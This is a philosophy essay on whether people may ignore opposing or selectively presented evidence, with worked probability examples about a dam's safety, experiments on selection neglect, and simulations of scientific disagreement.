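An obvious objection to Fantl is that people who wrongly think they know something will use his principle to ignore evidence they should heed. He replies that people can misapply any true conditional. For example, it is true that if a gun is empty, it is safe to pull the trigger, even though someone who wrongly thinks the gun is empty may shoot a person. He grants that his book offers little advice on how to tell when you know something, which he regards as a task for epistemology in general.

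The comparison also shows that his principle lacks a simple test of whether it applies. You can open a gun and see whether it is loaded. One of the best ways for Anna to check whether she knows that the dam is safe is to see whether her belief survives the evidence that worried Ben, but the principle would let her skip that step. Someone who believes that the Holocaust occurred, by contrast, can check that belief against an enormous documentary record and the agreement of historians without reading a book by a denier.

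Fantl does establish the narrower point that your failure to refute an opponent's argument doesn't by itself show that you must become less confident. Kelly agrees that Zeno's contemporaries could reasonably reject his arguments about motion, although they almost certainly lacked the mathematics to say what was wrong with them. Everyone, including Zeno, had excellent evidence that things move.

### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

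People seldom ignore opposing evidence as Kripke's dogmatist does. Kelly discusses a 1979 study in which the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave people who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters murder the same mixed set of studies. Both sides tended to become more confident of what they already believed. They read the unwelcome studies more closely than the welcome ones, and the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, whom Kelly quotes, judged that most of their criticisms were fair. So people can examine their opponents' evidence carefully and still end up disagreeing more.

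Kelly distinguishes two ways a prior belief might lead someone to reject an argument. Suppose that Cebes, a character in Plato's *Phaedo*, is sure that the soul is not immortal, and Socrates gives him an argument that it is. Cebes might reject the argument simply on the ground that its conclusion is false, as a dogmatist would. Or his disbelief might make him search so carefully that he finds an ambiguity he would otherwise have missed. In the second case his rejection is legitimate, because he now rejects the argument for its ambiguity. It also passes the test of symmetry, since Socrates can look at the ambiguous sentence and see the mistake for himself.

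Prior beliefs also affect which explanations people look for. If a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour, someone who already believes in deterrence will probably accept that as the explanation. A sceptic will look for another one, and if she finds a good one, the figures will support deterrence less strongly for her than for the believer. Kelly thinks this can be reasonable, because how far evidence supports a hypothesis depends partly on which rival explanations you know of. He also doesn't think that everyone must give all evidence equal time. How long to spend on an argument is a practical question, which can depend on whether you have a plane to catch. Scientists spend far more effort on results that conflict with their theories than on those that fit, and Kelly doesn't consider them unreasonable.

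Lord, Ross and Lepper went further and suggested that people with well-founded opinions may justifiably give less weight to studies that conflict with those opinions. Kelly rejects this as a milder form of dogmatism, because the order in which people read the studies would again affect what they should conclude.

He also thinks that a person who learns about this tendency has to correct for it. Suppose everything you know about a man called Leopold comes from someone who passes on everything bad about him and nothing good. You can reasonably think badly of Leopold until you find this out, and then you must adjust your opinion. Similarly, if Anna has believed for ten years that the dam is safe, she may have a long list of real faults in the reports that criticised it. But she probably never checked the favourable reports as carefully, so she should be less confident than the list alone would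 justify.

*Open mindedness as a corrective virtue* replies directly to Fantl that being open-minded is valuable because it counteracts confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what you already believe. Fantl takes the bias seriously too. He warns that finding a flaw in an argument sometimes shouldn't make you much more confident, because people find flaws even in sound arguments they dislike. The bias also makes his permission riskier to use, since it strengthens people's impression that they know, whether or not they do.

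### When specialists disagree

Specialists who disagree with each other can't use most of the defences in this debate. They can't plead inexperience, and Fantl says that experts should be more troubled than novices when they can't find a flaw. The statistician whose credence fell to 0.51 shows by how much. Her field has no consensus for her to appeal to. She can point to mistakes in her opponents' work only if she reads it, and they have probably found mistakes in hers.

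When experts disagree, the public also loses its best defence for refusing to look. If half the inspectors think the dam is unsafe, a householder no longer has a good reason to be 95 per cent confident that it is safe. He may still decide that he would learn little from the drill logs, but he can't leave them unread and remain as sure as he was when the inspectors agreed.

In some disputes between specialists, each is a novice with the other's evidence, so inexperience seems to matter again. Suppose that Anna understands only water pressure and Ben understands only rock. If each claims to know the answer, each can cite Fantl's conditions for dismissing what the other has found. At most one of them knows, and neither can tell which from how sure they feel. If both refuse to look, nobody puts the pressure readings and the drill logs together, although the safety of the dam depends on both.

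Fantl's own account suggests how Ben could respond. Fantl observes that a writer who presents the other side's case well also gives readers the skills and background to judge the writer's own argument, which makes it harder for them to dismiss that argument while keeping their knowledge. Ben could take Anna through whatever in the drill logs counts for or against the dam, and teach her to read them as he goes. If she still can't find a flaw in his reasoning, she can no longer blame her inexperience.

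## What biased evidence is worth to someone who knows it is biased

Ben can teach Anna to read drill logs, but she would still have reason to worry if someone else chose which logs he brought. Many people give this worry as their reason for not reading the other side. Thorstad would respond by asking what good the reading is likely to do. Fantl would let someone who knows the answer remain unmoved, however the evidence was collected. Flores and Woodard become cautious when disinformation has distorted the evidence. Yet biased evidence can be useful to a reader who allows for the bias, and in simple cases we can calculate how useful.

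### Forged logs, missing logs and slanted summaries

Some of the logs in the construction file could be forged. Or every log could be genuine, but somebody removed the dull ones. Or the logs could be genuine and complete, but come with a summary that calls every hairline crack a fault.

A slanted summary does little harm if the records come with it, because Anna can read the logs herself or ask someone she trusts to read them. If she has only the summary, she has to guess how much its author exaggerated. A forged log is more dangerous, but another record may contradict it. Missing logs are the hardest to notice. Anna could check every log in the file against the drillers' notebooks, find them all accurate, and still be badly misled about the foundation.

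These biases can enter a study at different stages. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2023) models a researcher who runs a randomised trial and an evaluator who decides whether to approve the finding, knowing that the researcher may manipulate the trial. The researcher can choose which subjects to study, which of them get the treatment, or which results to report. A reader can in principle undo selective reporting by obtaining the unreported results, but she can't undo a biased choice of subjects in this way, because nobody has results for the people the researcher left out.

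### Why free evidence should not hurt

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised a puzzle about a theory of probability on which a hypothesis has one probability relative to a little evidence and another relative to a lot, and both are correct. He asked why anyone should then prefer the probability based on more evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 by proving that, for someone who updates by Bayes's rule and maximises expected value, looking at free evidence before a decision never lowers the decision's expected value. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) describes Good's proof and its forerunners. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he left unpublished.

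The idea behind the proof is that Anna can always look at the evidence and then do what she would have done anyway. Let *a* be any act open to her, *H* any hypothesis about the dam, and *E* anything she might see when she looks. U(a, H) is the value of doing *a* if *H* is true. If she decides now, she must pick one act for every case, and the best she can expect is

max over a of [ Σ over E, Σ over H, of P(H and E) × U(a, H) ]

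If she looks first, she can pick the best act for each thing she might see, and she can expect

Σ over E of [ max over a of Σ over H of P(H and E) × U(a, H) ]

The two lines differ only in where the maximum is taken. Choosing separately for each *E* can't do worse than choosing once for all of them, because making the same choice every time is one of the options. It does better unless the same act is best for every *E*.

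The proof has several conditions. Looking must take no money, time or effort, and must not change Anna's options or the values of their outcomes. She must have a definite probability for each possibility. She must be certain that she will update by Bayes's rule and then choose the act with the highest expected value. Exactly one of the things she might learn must be true, and she must be able to tell which. Whether the dam is safe must not depend on her choice.

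The theorem also concerns only what Anna can expect before she looks. She could be unlucky and learn something true that misleads her, as Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information*.

The proof doesn't require the evidence to be fair. A biased source affects how probable each *E* is under each hypothesis, but the theorem still holds as long as Anna's probabilities take this into account. It holds even if the source lies, provided that she treats what she learns as "the man said the survey was favourable" and not as "the survey was favourable". Suppose a survey of the dam is favourable with probability 0.6 if the dam is safe and 0.2 if it is unsafe, and the man who reports it lies about half the unfavourable results. He will then report a favourable result with probability 0.8 if the dam is safe and 0.6 if it is unsafe. If Anna starts at even odds, a favourable report from him should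 raise her probability that the dam is safe only to 0.57, whereas one from an honest man would raise it to 0.75.

A report can make you more confident that something happened without making you certain. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends Good's result to people who revise their beliefs on such uncertain information, using the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's generalisation of Bayes's rule.

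### An advocate with several surveys

The effect of selecting evidence can be calculated. Suppose that the reservoir is empty and the dam's owner wants to refill it. After allowing for Ben's opinion, Anna puts the probability that the dam is safe at 0.5. The owner commissions several new surveys, each independently favourable with probability 0.6 if the dam is safe and 0.2 if it is unsafe. He then sends Anna an advocate who never lies. The advocate shows her one favourable survey if there is one, and otherwise nothing.

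If the owner commissioned three surveys and the dam is safe, the probability that all three are unfavourable is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064. The advocate therefore has something to show with probability 0.936. If the dam is unsafe, all three are unfavourable with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512, and he has something to show with probability 0.488. When Anna sees a favourable survey, her credence should become

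0.936 / (0.936 + 0.488) ≈ 0.66

If she forgot about the other two surveys and treated this one as the only one, she would move to 0.75. If the advocate arrives with nothing, her credence should become

0.064 / (0.064 + 0.512) ≈ 0.11

His silence is much stronger evidence than his survey, because an advocate for a safe dam would almost certainly have found something to show.

Now suppose that Anna simply has to say whether the dam is safe. Without hearing the advocate, she has a 0.50 chance of being right. If she hears him, she will say "safe" when he shows her a survey and "unsafe" when he doesn't, and she will be right with probability

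(0.5 × 0.936) + (0.5 × 0.512) ≈ 0.72

So she should hear him, although she knows that he has picked his evidence to persuade her. One survey chosen at random would make her right with probability 0.70. She does slightly better with the advocate because he has looked through three surveys, and she can learn something if he fails to find a favourable one.

This advantage disappears as the owner commissions more surveys. With ten, the advocate will have at least one favourable survey with probability 0.9999 if the dam is safe and 0.89 if it isn't. Seeing it should move Anna only to 0.53, and hearing him raises her chance of being right only to 0.55. His silence would still be very strong evidence that the dam is unsafe, but he will very rarely have to be silent.

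### How looking can make a reader worse off

With ten surveys, the advocate's evidence is nearly worthless to a careful reader and may harm a careless one. Suppose refilling the reservoir is worth +3 if the dam is safe and −7 if it is unsafe, and leaving it empty is worth 0. Anna should refill it only if her credence that the dam is safe is above 0.7, where the expected gain and loss balance. At 0.5, she leaves it empty.

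If she allows for the selection, the advocate's survey takes her to 0.53 and she still leaves the reservoir empty, so she has gained nothing and lost nothing. If she forgets the other nine surveys, she moves to 0.75 and refills it. The expected value of having looked is then

(0.5 × 0.9999 × 3) − (0.5 × 0.893 × 7) ≈ −1.6

She would have done better to refuse to hear the advocate. The table gives the figures for different numbers of surveys. The reader who forgets that the advocate selects what to show also draws no conclusion from the advocate's silence, so she leaves the reservoir empty if the advocate has nothing to show.

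| Surveys commissioned | Correct credence after a favourable one | Correct credence after silence | Chance of judging correctly | Expected gain if she allows for selection | Expected gain if she forgets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.001 | 0.55 | 0 | −1.6 |

Forgetting the selection leads her to the wrong decision only when the credence she needs to act lies between the correct figure and the inflated one. If refilling were worth +3 or −3, she would need only 0.5, and the favourable survey would lead both readers to refill. So forgetting the selection may do real damage when a person has to act on the evidence, whereas someone reading out of curiosity risks holding an opinion too firmly.

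### Where the theorem stops applying

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false". That is fair if the conclusion means, without qualification, that free evidence never hurts. But the theorem depends on certain conditions, and biased evidence makes several of them harder to satisfy.

The most obvious reason to skip biased evidence is that examining it takes time. As Neth says, nobody thinks you have to read every review before you buy a vacuum cleaner. When the owner has commissioned ten surveys, hearing the advocate raises Anna's chance of being right by about five percentage points, and she could probably raise it more by spending the same hour inspecting the dam.

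She may also not know how the advocate chose his evidence. The theorem still applies if she can assign a probability to each possibility. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the owner commissioned one survey or ten. A favourable survey should then move her probability to 0.59, which is too low for her to refill the reservoir, so the survey alone is useless for her decision. But if she can also find out how many surveys there were, half the time she will learn that there was only one, and looking at the survey will then be worth 0.2 to her. Finding out is therefore worth 0.1 on average. She can't rely on the owner to tell her, since an owner who commissioned ten surveys would like her to believe there was one. The drilling contractor's invoices might be a better source.

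Often she won't be able to assign even rough probabilities to the number of surveys. Some philosophers think she should then have *imprecise credences*, which are ranges of probability instead of single figures. If all Anna knows is that there were between one and ten surveys, a favourable one would take her from exactly 0.5 to somewhere between 0.53 and 0.75. Because that range includes 0.7, it would no longer be clear whether she should refill the reservoir, whereas before she looked it was clear that she shouldn't. If she might refill it after looking, then looking is a good bet if there was only one survey and a bad bet if there were ten.

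It seems irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, but it also seems rational to have imprecise beliefs. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2015) examines this conflict. Bradley and Steele prefer theories on which people with imprecise beliefs may avoid free evidence but never have to. On that view, not knowing how somebody chose the evidence can make it permissible for Anna to refuse to look at it, but can't oblige her to refuse.

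Neth focuses on the condition that you are certain you will update correctly. He argues that hardly anyone should be certain of this, since psychologists have documented many ways people update incorrectly. In his main example, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin that may be biased either way. A modest bet on heads or tails pays $1 if she is right and loses $1 if she is wrong, while a reckless bet pays $2 or loses $10. She can also refuse to bet.

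If she sees the first toss, she should become two-thirds confident that the second will land the same way. A modest bet would then have an expected value of a third of a dollar. But she thinks she might overreact, become 90 per cent confident and take the reckless bet, which by her present estimate has an expected value of −$2. If ε is the probability that she overreacts, then seeing the first toss is worth

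(1/3)(1 − ε) − 2ε

dollars to her. This is negative whenever ε is above 1/7. Ann should then refuse to watch the toss, although it is free, relevant and perfectly honest. She doesn't have to be someone who actually overreacts. It is enough that she has good reason to think she might.

Neth uses this result to explain why it can be reasonable to mark essays without knowing who wrote them, or to stop checking a share portfolio every day. It can also be reasonable to refuse to listen to a manipulative person, even if everything he says is true. The advocate is such a person, and a careful reader gains nothing from him when there are ten surveys. So if refilling the reservoir depends on Anna's verdict, and there is any chance she will forget that he selected his evidence, the expected outcome is worse if she listens to him than if she doesn't.

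This resembles the argument that people who can't judge technical evidence may do better not to read it, but it also applies to skilled readers. Anna could understand every page of the survey and still forget the nine other surveys she hasn't seen. She could guard against this without training in geology, by writing down before the advocate arrives how far one favourable survey out of ten should move her, and then keeping to that figure.

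*The Value of Biased Information* (Das 2023) discusses inquiries that are bound to raise your confidence. Suppose you are 99 per cent confident that a wall is red, and allow a 1 per cent chance that it is white with red light on it. Either way it will look red. Some philosophers hold that when you look, your evidence can be that the wall *is* red, even if the lighting has fooled you. On that view, you will end up certain that the wall is red whatever its colour. Suppose you must also choose between a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red and a payment of 0.995 whatever its colour. By your present estimate the bet is worth only 0.99, so you should take the payment. After looking, you would take the bet instead, so you should choose before you look. Das also constructs a more complicated case in which everything you learn is true but you can't always tell what you have learned.

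Many readers will reply that your evidence is only that the wall looks red, which you knew in advance it would, so looking would not change your confidence. The same reasoning is useful to Anna. With ten surveys, she can be 95 per cent sure before the meeting that the advocate will show her a favourable one, so seeing it shouldn't change her mind much. Before she hears any biased source, she can ask how likely she would be to see something just as impressive if the source were wrong.

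### Whether people remember what they haven't seen

The case for looking at selected evidence thus depends on whether people correct for selection. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested this in a laboratory at the University of Bonn. A computer drew six numbers at random, each 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Each participant saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed more of the numbers, selected to favour that guess. If the participant had guessed "above", it showed every remaining number above 100, and added lower ones only if there were fewer than three. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a test on it before starting.

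The correction is easy. After a guess of "above", any hidden number must be 50, 70 or 90, so a participant should count it as 70, the average of the three. In one task, the participant first saw 150, and the computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. These four numbers average 130, but counting the two hidden numbers as 70 each brings the average of all six to 110, which was the true answer.

Enke compared 74 people who had to make this correction themselves with 38 people for whom the computer made it, by displaying a 70 or a 130 in place of each hidden number. Both groups had the same information. In the task just described, the people who saw the substitutes gave an average estimate of 109.8, and those who had to remember the hidden numbers gave 119.4. Over all eight tasks, Enke measured neglect of the hidden numbers on a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is the plain average of the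 visible numbers. Having to remember the hidden numbers increased neglect by 0.4 to 0.6.

That average combines people who behaved very differently. Across three versions of the experiment with 224 participants, about 60 per cent were best described as making either the full correction or none at all. Enke classified 51 people, nearly one in four, as ignoring the hidden numbers completely or almost completely. If Anna thought she had about the same chance of doing this, hearing the advocate with ten surveys would leave her about 0.4 worse off in expectation.

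People seem to go wrong mostly because they don't think of the missing numbers, and less because they can't do the sums. When Enke added an on-screen reminder about the numbers participants couldn't see, neglect fell by about half. Neglect rose when he made the visible numbers harder to average, although working out a hidden number was as easy as before. Six practice tasks with feedback made no difference. The feedback told participants the true average and what they would have earned, but not why their answers were wrong.

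Other experiments replace the computer with a person who wants to influence the reader. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had one player learn some private information and decide whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and kept bad news to themselves, and many of the others weren't suspicious enough of silence. In theory, silence shouldn't help the informed player, because if the other player assumed the worst whenever she heard nothing, everyone with anything better to report would report it. Repeated feedback helped, unlike in Enke's experiment. In a working paper on the project, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) also found that people judged silence better when they knew how often players with good and bad information had disclosed it. This is some evidence that people interpret selected evidence better when they know how it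 was selected.

In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, players revealed more unfavourable facts when they could reveal one or two facts instead of at most one. They did so because they expected others to become suspicious if they revealed one fact and withheld the other, but the others did not become more suspicious.

The advocate who picks one survey out of ten most closely resembles the informed player in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), who chooses what to show from a larger pool of evidence that the other player can verify. The experiment was designed to separate the effect of choosing the best items from the effect of withholding some, and people's behaviour agreed with the theory's main qualitative predictions. So people respond to selection in roughly the right direction, even if many of them correct for it too little.

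These results probably don't apply directly to reading an opponent. Enke's computer selected numbers that agreed with what the participant had already guessed, so his experiment is closer to reading your own side's newspaper. People are more critical of unwelcome evidence, as the death-penalty study showed, and they may discount an opponent's evidence too much, which is also a mistake. If the owner commissioned only one survey and Anna dismisses it because the owner paid for it, she loses the 0.2 she would have gained by reading it honestly.

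### When to decline, and when to ask for the rest

In the worked example, most of the loss comes from how little the advocate shows Anna. If he gave her all ten surveys, her chance of judging correctly would rise from 0.55 to 0.91. Having the surveys before she decides about the reservoir would be worth about 1.1 to her, compared with 1.5 for knowing for certain whether the dam was safe.

She doesn't need to see the unfavourable surveys. If the advocate shows her every favourable one and she knows that there were ten in all, she can work out how many were unfavourable. Three favourable surveys would take her to 0.96 if she thought there were no others, but she should move to 0.17 once she knows that the other seven were unfavourable. The total is therefore the number she most needs, and the advocate would rather not mention it.

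Hearing a second advocate helps less than it may appear to. Suppose someone who wants the reservoir kept empty goes through the same ten surveys and shows Anna an unfavourable one. He will nearly always find one, just as the owner's advocate will nearly always find a favourable one. Her chance of being right stays at 0.55. Two selected surveys can give the impression of a balanced debate, but she learns almost nothing from them about the other eight.

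Suspected bias can therefore excuse Anna from reading the evidence. If she knows that a source would show her much the same thing whether or not it was right, and she can't find out what it left out, she has little to gain from reading it. She has a stronger excuse if she must act on her conclusion and has reason to think she will take the evidence at face value. But she still isn't entitled to count the evidence against the person who offered it, since even the survey picked from ten should raise her credence slightly. Nor can she ignore an honest opinion such as Ben's.

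She has much less of an excuse for ignoring evidence when she only suspects bias and could find out how somebody chose it. In the case where the owner may have commissioned one survey or ten, refusing to look because he might have picked the survey would leave her where she started. Checking the invoices could show that the survey was worth acting on. The same is true of slanted summaries when the records are available. In both cases her suspicion is a reason to ask how somebody chose the evidence, which often takes less time than reading it.

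It also helps to know that a source has tried hard to make its case. If a rich owner has searched for years and his advocate's best survey is weak, Anna can infer that the others are no stronger, but only if she looks at the best one. The strongest evidence in the example was that the advocate had nothing more to show, and someone who refuses to hear biased opponents at all would never notice this.

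Anna should ask the same question about her own file. She has no particular reason to think that whoever compiled the monitoring records was more neutral than whoever compiled the construction records, and even the people who stay in a debate may be a selected group. If possible selection justified Anna in not reading Ben's file, it would also justify Ben in not reading hers.

How much Anna then has to read depends partly on where she starts. So far she has been undecided. If she had started with a probability of 0.2 that the dam was safe, a single favourable survey would have moved her only to 0.43, even if nobody had selected it, and she would still have thought the dam unsafe. People who already disagree with a source will often keep their answer after reading one article from it, and they may conclude that the other side has nothing to teach them. But learning that five out of ten surveys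 were favourable would have moved Anna from 0.2 to 0.65, and she could have learned this only by asking for the whole set.

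## Whether the duty falls on each person or on the group

Studying all ten surveys might take Anna a week. If forty engineers with opinions about the dam each did the same, they would spend forty weeks in total. A few of them could instead study the surveys and tell the others what they found. A profession may therefore need some of its members, but not all, to examine the opposing evidence. Some philosophers of science also argue that groups do better when some members are slow to change their minds, which may look like a further excuse for not responding to an opponent.

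### How a group can agree too soon

At the end of the nineteenth century, doctors had two explanations for peptic ulcers, bacteria and acid. In 1954 a large study by E. Palmer seemed to refute the bacterial explanation, and most researchers gave it up. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s, when they discovered the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. Šešelja argues that researchers in the 1950s still had promising ways to develop the bacterial explanation and abandoned it too early.

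If everyone works on whichever theory currently looks best, nobody may be left to find out that another is better. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, studies this danger with a computer model. In models of this type, simulated scientists choose between slot machines, which stand for rival theories and pay out at different rates. The scientists don't know the rates, so they play, tell their neighbours the results and revise their estimates. A run of bad luck can make the better machine look worse. If everyone hears about it at once, they may all stop playing that machine and never learn that it was only bad luck.

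Zollman finds two ways to keep the scientists trying both machines for longer. One is to limit how much they hear from each other, and the other is to start them with extreme beliefs, which take a lot of evidence to change. If he does both, the scientists never agree.

Rosenstock, O’Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that the benefit of limiting information through fewer connections does not hold up when they change the model's settings. They argue that only robust results should guide real communities, and call reducing contact between scientists "a robustly poor recommendation". That benefit therefore gives little support to someone who doesn't want to read Ben's file and says that her ignorance of it keeps the profession diverse. The remaining method is for scientists to hear everything but be slow to give up their opinions.

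### Testing beliefs and choices of work together

In *The Mix Matters*, Justin, Šešelja and colleagues (2025) simulate scientists as agents playing slot machines to test whether scientists should stand firm or conciliate by moving towards their peers' opinions. Their main innovation is to set how agents respond to disagreement separately from how they choose what to work on.

There are two machines. One pays out 50.1 per cent of the time and the other 50.0 per cent. Each agent keeps a count of successes and failures for each machine, and her credence that the next play will succeed is

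successes / (successes + failures)

Each agent starts with made-up counts of successes and failures, drawn at random between 1 and 250, so that the agents disagree at first. The counts also determine how easily an agent changes her mind. After 10 successes and 10 failures, her credence is 0.5, and ten more successes would raise it to 0.67. After 10,000 of each, it is also 0.5, but ten more successes would hardly move it. Justin and colleagues call the second belief more resilient.

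In each round, every agent picks a machine, plays it 1,000 times and shares the results with the whole group. Everyone updates on all the results. The agents then tell each other their credences and respond in one of three ways:

- Steadfast agents ignore the others' credences.
- Agents who practise belief conciliation adopt the group's average credence.
- Agents who practise resilience conciliation keep their credences but hold them less firmly.

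For the last group, if N is the number of plays behind an agent's belief, c is her credence and cⱼ is a colleague's, the new number is

N − 10,000 × Σ|c − cⱼ|

So if a single colleague's credence differs from hers by 0.01, she treats her belief as though it rested on 100 fewer plays. This might be sensible when some colleagues think her estimate is too high and others think it is too low, so she has no clear direction in which to move it.

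The zetetic norm determines which machine an agent plays next. Under the simplest norm, she always plays the one she thinks is better. Under a more exploratory norm, she does the same, except that each round she has a 0.5 per cent chance of playing the other. Under the third, which Justin and colleagues call rational inertia, she stays with her current machine until the other has looked better for ten rounds.

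They ran the combinations for groups of 3 to 12 agents, 1,000 times each, for 10,000 rounds. A run counted as a success if the whole group had settled on the better machine by the end.

| How agents choose a machine | How steadfast and conciliatory groups compared |
|---|---|
| Always the one they think better | Steadfast groups succeeded significantly more often |
| Usually the one they think better, with a 0.5 per cent chance of the other | They succeeded equally often |
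| Stay until the other has looked better for 10 rounds | Both did better than in the first row, and steadfast groups did best |
| Stay until the other has looked better for 50 rounds (groups of ten) | Steadfast groups succeeded 95.7 per cent of the time and conciliatory groups 93.1 per cent |

The first row shows the danger Zollman described. In 1,000 plays, luck typically moves a machine's observed success rate by about 1.6 percentage points, which is sixteen times the real difference between the two machines. The group could still tell them apart over 10,000 rounds if it kept playing both. But agents who average their credences always agree, so they all play the same machine. If luck favours the worse machine early on, they all move to it and get no more results from the better one. Steadfast agents disagree for longer, so as a group they keep playing both machines for longer.

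A little exploration provides the same protection. An agent with a 0.5 per cent chance of trying the other machine does so in about 50 of the 10,000 rounds. That was enough for the conciliatory groups to catch up, although groups of most sizes still failed occasionally. Inertia also helps, because agents who are slow to switch keep both machines in use whatever they believe. Standing firm never did worse than conciliating, but it was clearly better only when agents' choices closely followed their beliefs.

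An earlier simulation by the philosopher Igor Douven seemed to show a trade-off between speed and accuracy instead. His steadfast agents got fairly close to the truth quickly, while his conciliatory agents took longer and ended up closer. Justin and colleagues trace this to the weight the agents gave new data in forming their opinions, which was half for the steadfast agents and only a tenth for the conciliatory ones. When both groups gave new data half the weight, the conciliatory agents were at least as accurate and the trade-off disappeared.

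### What the slot machines leave out

For Anna, the simulation's most important omission is that no agent has an unread file. Every agent receives everyone else's full results in every round, without effort. A steadfast agent ignores her colleagues' opinions but uses all their evidence, like an engineer who reads the whole construction file and disregards only Ben's 0.2. The simulation therefore does not support standing firm by refusing to look at the evidence. It is about how a group should divide the work of producing evidence, and does not directly show how to divide the work of examining it.

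The agents also never misread, invent or hide a result, and everyone in a group follows the same pair of norms. A real profession might do well with a few stubborn members among many who conciliate.

Justin and colleagues add that real scientists can't always choose how to inquire. Exploring a second hypothesis may be cheap in cognitive psychology but far too expensive in experimental physics. Medical researchers may be unable to keep giving patients a drug they believe is much worse than the alternative. The team claims to have shown only that norms of inquiry can affect whether conciliation harms a group, not to have found the best combination. Pesonen notes in *Highly idealized models of scientific inquiry as conceptual systems* that there is active debate about how much anyone can learn from such simplified models.

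### Keeping a belief and keeping on working

Kirk Lougheed argues for standing firm without relying on simulations. In *The Epistemic Value of Deep Disagreements*, Lougheed (2018) holds that disagreement brings epistemic benefits that people lose if they conciliate, at least when they are engaged in inquiry. This claim is the core of what he calls the benefits to inquiry argument in his doctoral thesis (Lougheed 2019), which concludes that a researcher may reasonably keep a disputed belief related to her research if doing so will yield such benefits.

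Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt studied the dispute over *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species. They argue that standing firm can lead researchers to look for new evidence, examine their opponents' arguments more critically and notice anomalies they would otherwise have missed.

All of these benefits come from things researchers do. Suppose Anna thinks that silt is sealing the leaks in the dam and plans to install more instruments to find out. If Ben's opinion lowers her credence that the dam is safe to 0.58 and she installs them anyway, the profession gets the same readings as if she had stayed at 0.8. Justin and colleagues make this objection to De Cruz and De Smedt, and it also applies to Lougheed. A scientist can suspend judgement on a hypothesis and still gather evidence about it. Conciliation therefore doesn't destroy the benefits when researchers can keep working on ideas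 they no longer believe.

Lougheed could answer that few people can. Researchers may need conviction to get through years of failed experiments, and Anna might not bother with the instruments if she thought the dam only slightly more likely to be safe than not. This is a reasonable guess about psychology, though it can't be tested with slot machines. Even if it is true, it shows only that Anna's confidence is useful, not that the dam is any more likely to be safe. If she kept her credence at 0.8 for the good of research, she should still give the villagers a different figure when they asked whether to move out.

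The argument also seems to let anyone keep any belief by promising that benefits will come later. *Disagreement and Change of View*, the final chapter of Lougheed's book on the subject, discusses the worry that this would license irrational dogmatism. The argument itself limits what it permits. If Anna may stand firm because her dispute with Ben will expose mistakes, somebody has to look for those mistakes, and she can't claim the benefits of the dispute while ignoring what Ben has found. The argument therefore supports continuing to work on a disputed idea much better than it supports keeping full confidence in it, and it doesn't support leaving an opponent's evidence unexamined.

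Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025), in *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*, are more sympathetic to standing firm. They think scientists are under pressure both to conciliate, because a peer's dissent suggests they may be wrong, and to stand firm, because the group gains from diversity. Their main example is a dispute early in the COVID-19 pandemic between Johan Giesecke, who advised Sweden's public health agency, and Neil Ferguson, who led a team of modellers at Imperial College. The two disagreed about how many infected people would die and whether strict measures would save many lives in the long run. Cocchiaro and Trpin think both men may well have been rational to stand firm, partly because more evidence was on its way, but that researchers who reach different conclusions from the same evidence by the same method should usually conciliate.

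Cocchiaro and Trpin set two limits on this defence. Scientists must still engage with their peers and treat the disagreement as a sign that one of them may be wrong. They must also consider what happens if a government follows their advice and it is mistaken. Separating belief from work would reduce that risk, because each man could have kept developing his own analysis while telling ministers how far other experts disagreed with it.

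### How many people need to read the file

These arguments are about who should pursue which idea. To see how many people should examine the opposing evidence, return to the single construction file and suppose, as before, that a competent engineer misreads such a file one time in ten. If one engineer reads it on behalf of the other 39, they have a 10 per cent chance of getting the wrong report. If three read it separately and go by the majority, the report is wrong only when at least two of them misread the file:

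(3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.028

With five readers, the chance falls below 1 per cent, and the other 35 engineers would add very little by reading the file too.

Now suppose Anna leaves the reading to others. Her credence starts at 0.8, and three readers report that the file points to "unsafe". Her credence should fall to about 0.53. If she had read the file alone and reached the same verdict, it should have fallen only to 0.58, because she has a one in ten chance of misreading the file. So the verdict of three competent readers is a better guide than her own reading would be.

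But the calculation assumes that the readers make their mistakes independently. If half of each reader's mistakes come from a habit they all learned from the same textbook, they will all misread the file together one time in twenty, however many there are. Adding one reader with different training could then help more than adding ten with the same training. Cocchiaro and Trpin raise a similar doubt about Ferguson, who said in April 2020 that most epidemiologists agreed with him. Much of the relevant research had not yet been peer reviewed, so he may have been thinking of colleagues he knew, who may have shared his background.

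The calculation also treats the two files as independent, but some conclusions can be drawn only from both together. Suppose the drill logs record a thin seam of sand twelve metres down, and the pressure readings at that depth jumped once, in a wet spring. Either may be harmless alone, but together they suggest that water is moving through the sand. Readers who study only the construction file won't notice this, however careful they are. Somebody has to know both files, and a group that divides all its reading by specialism may have nobody who does.

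### Who should do the looking

A duty shared by forty people can easily go undone. If each engineer has a one in twenty chance of reading the file on her own initiative, the chance that nobody reads it is 0.95 to the power of 40, or about one in eight. Each may assume somebody else has read it. To be sure somebody does, the profession has to assign the job to particular people.

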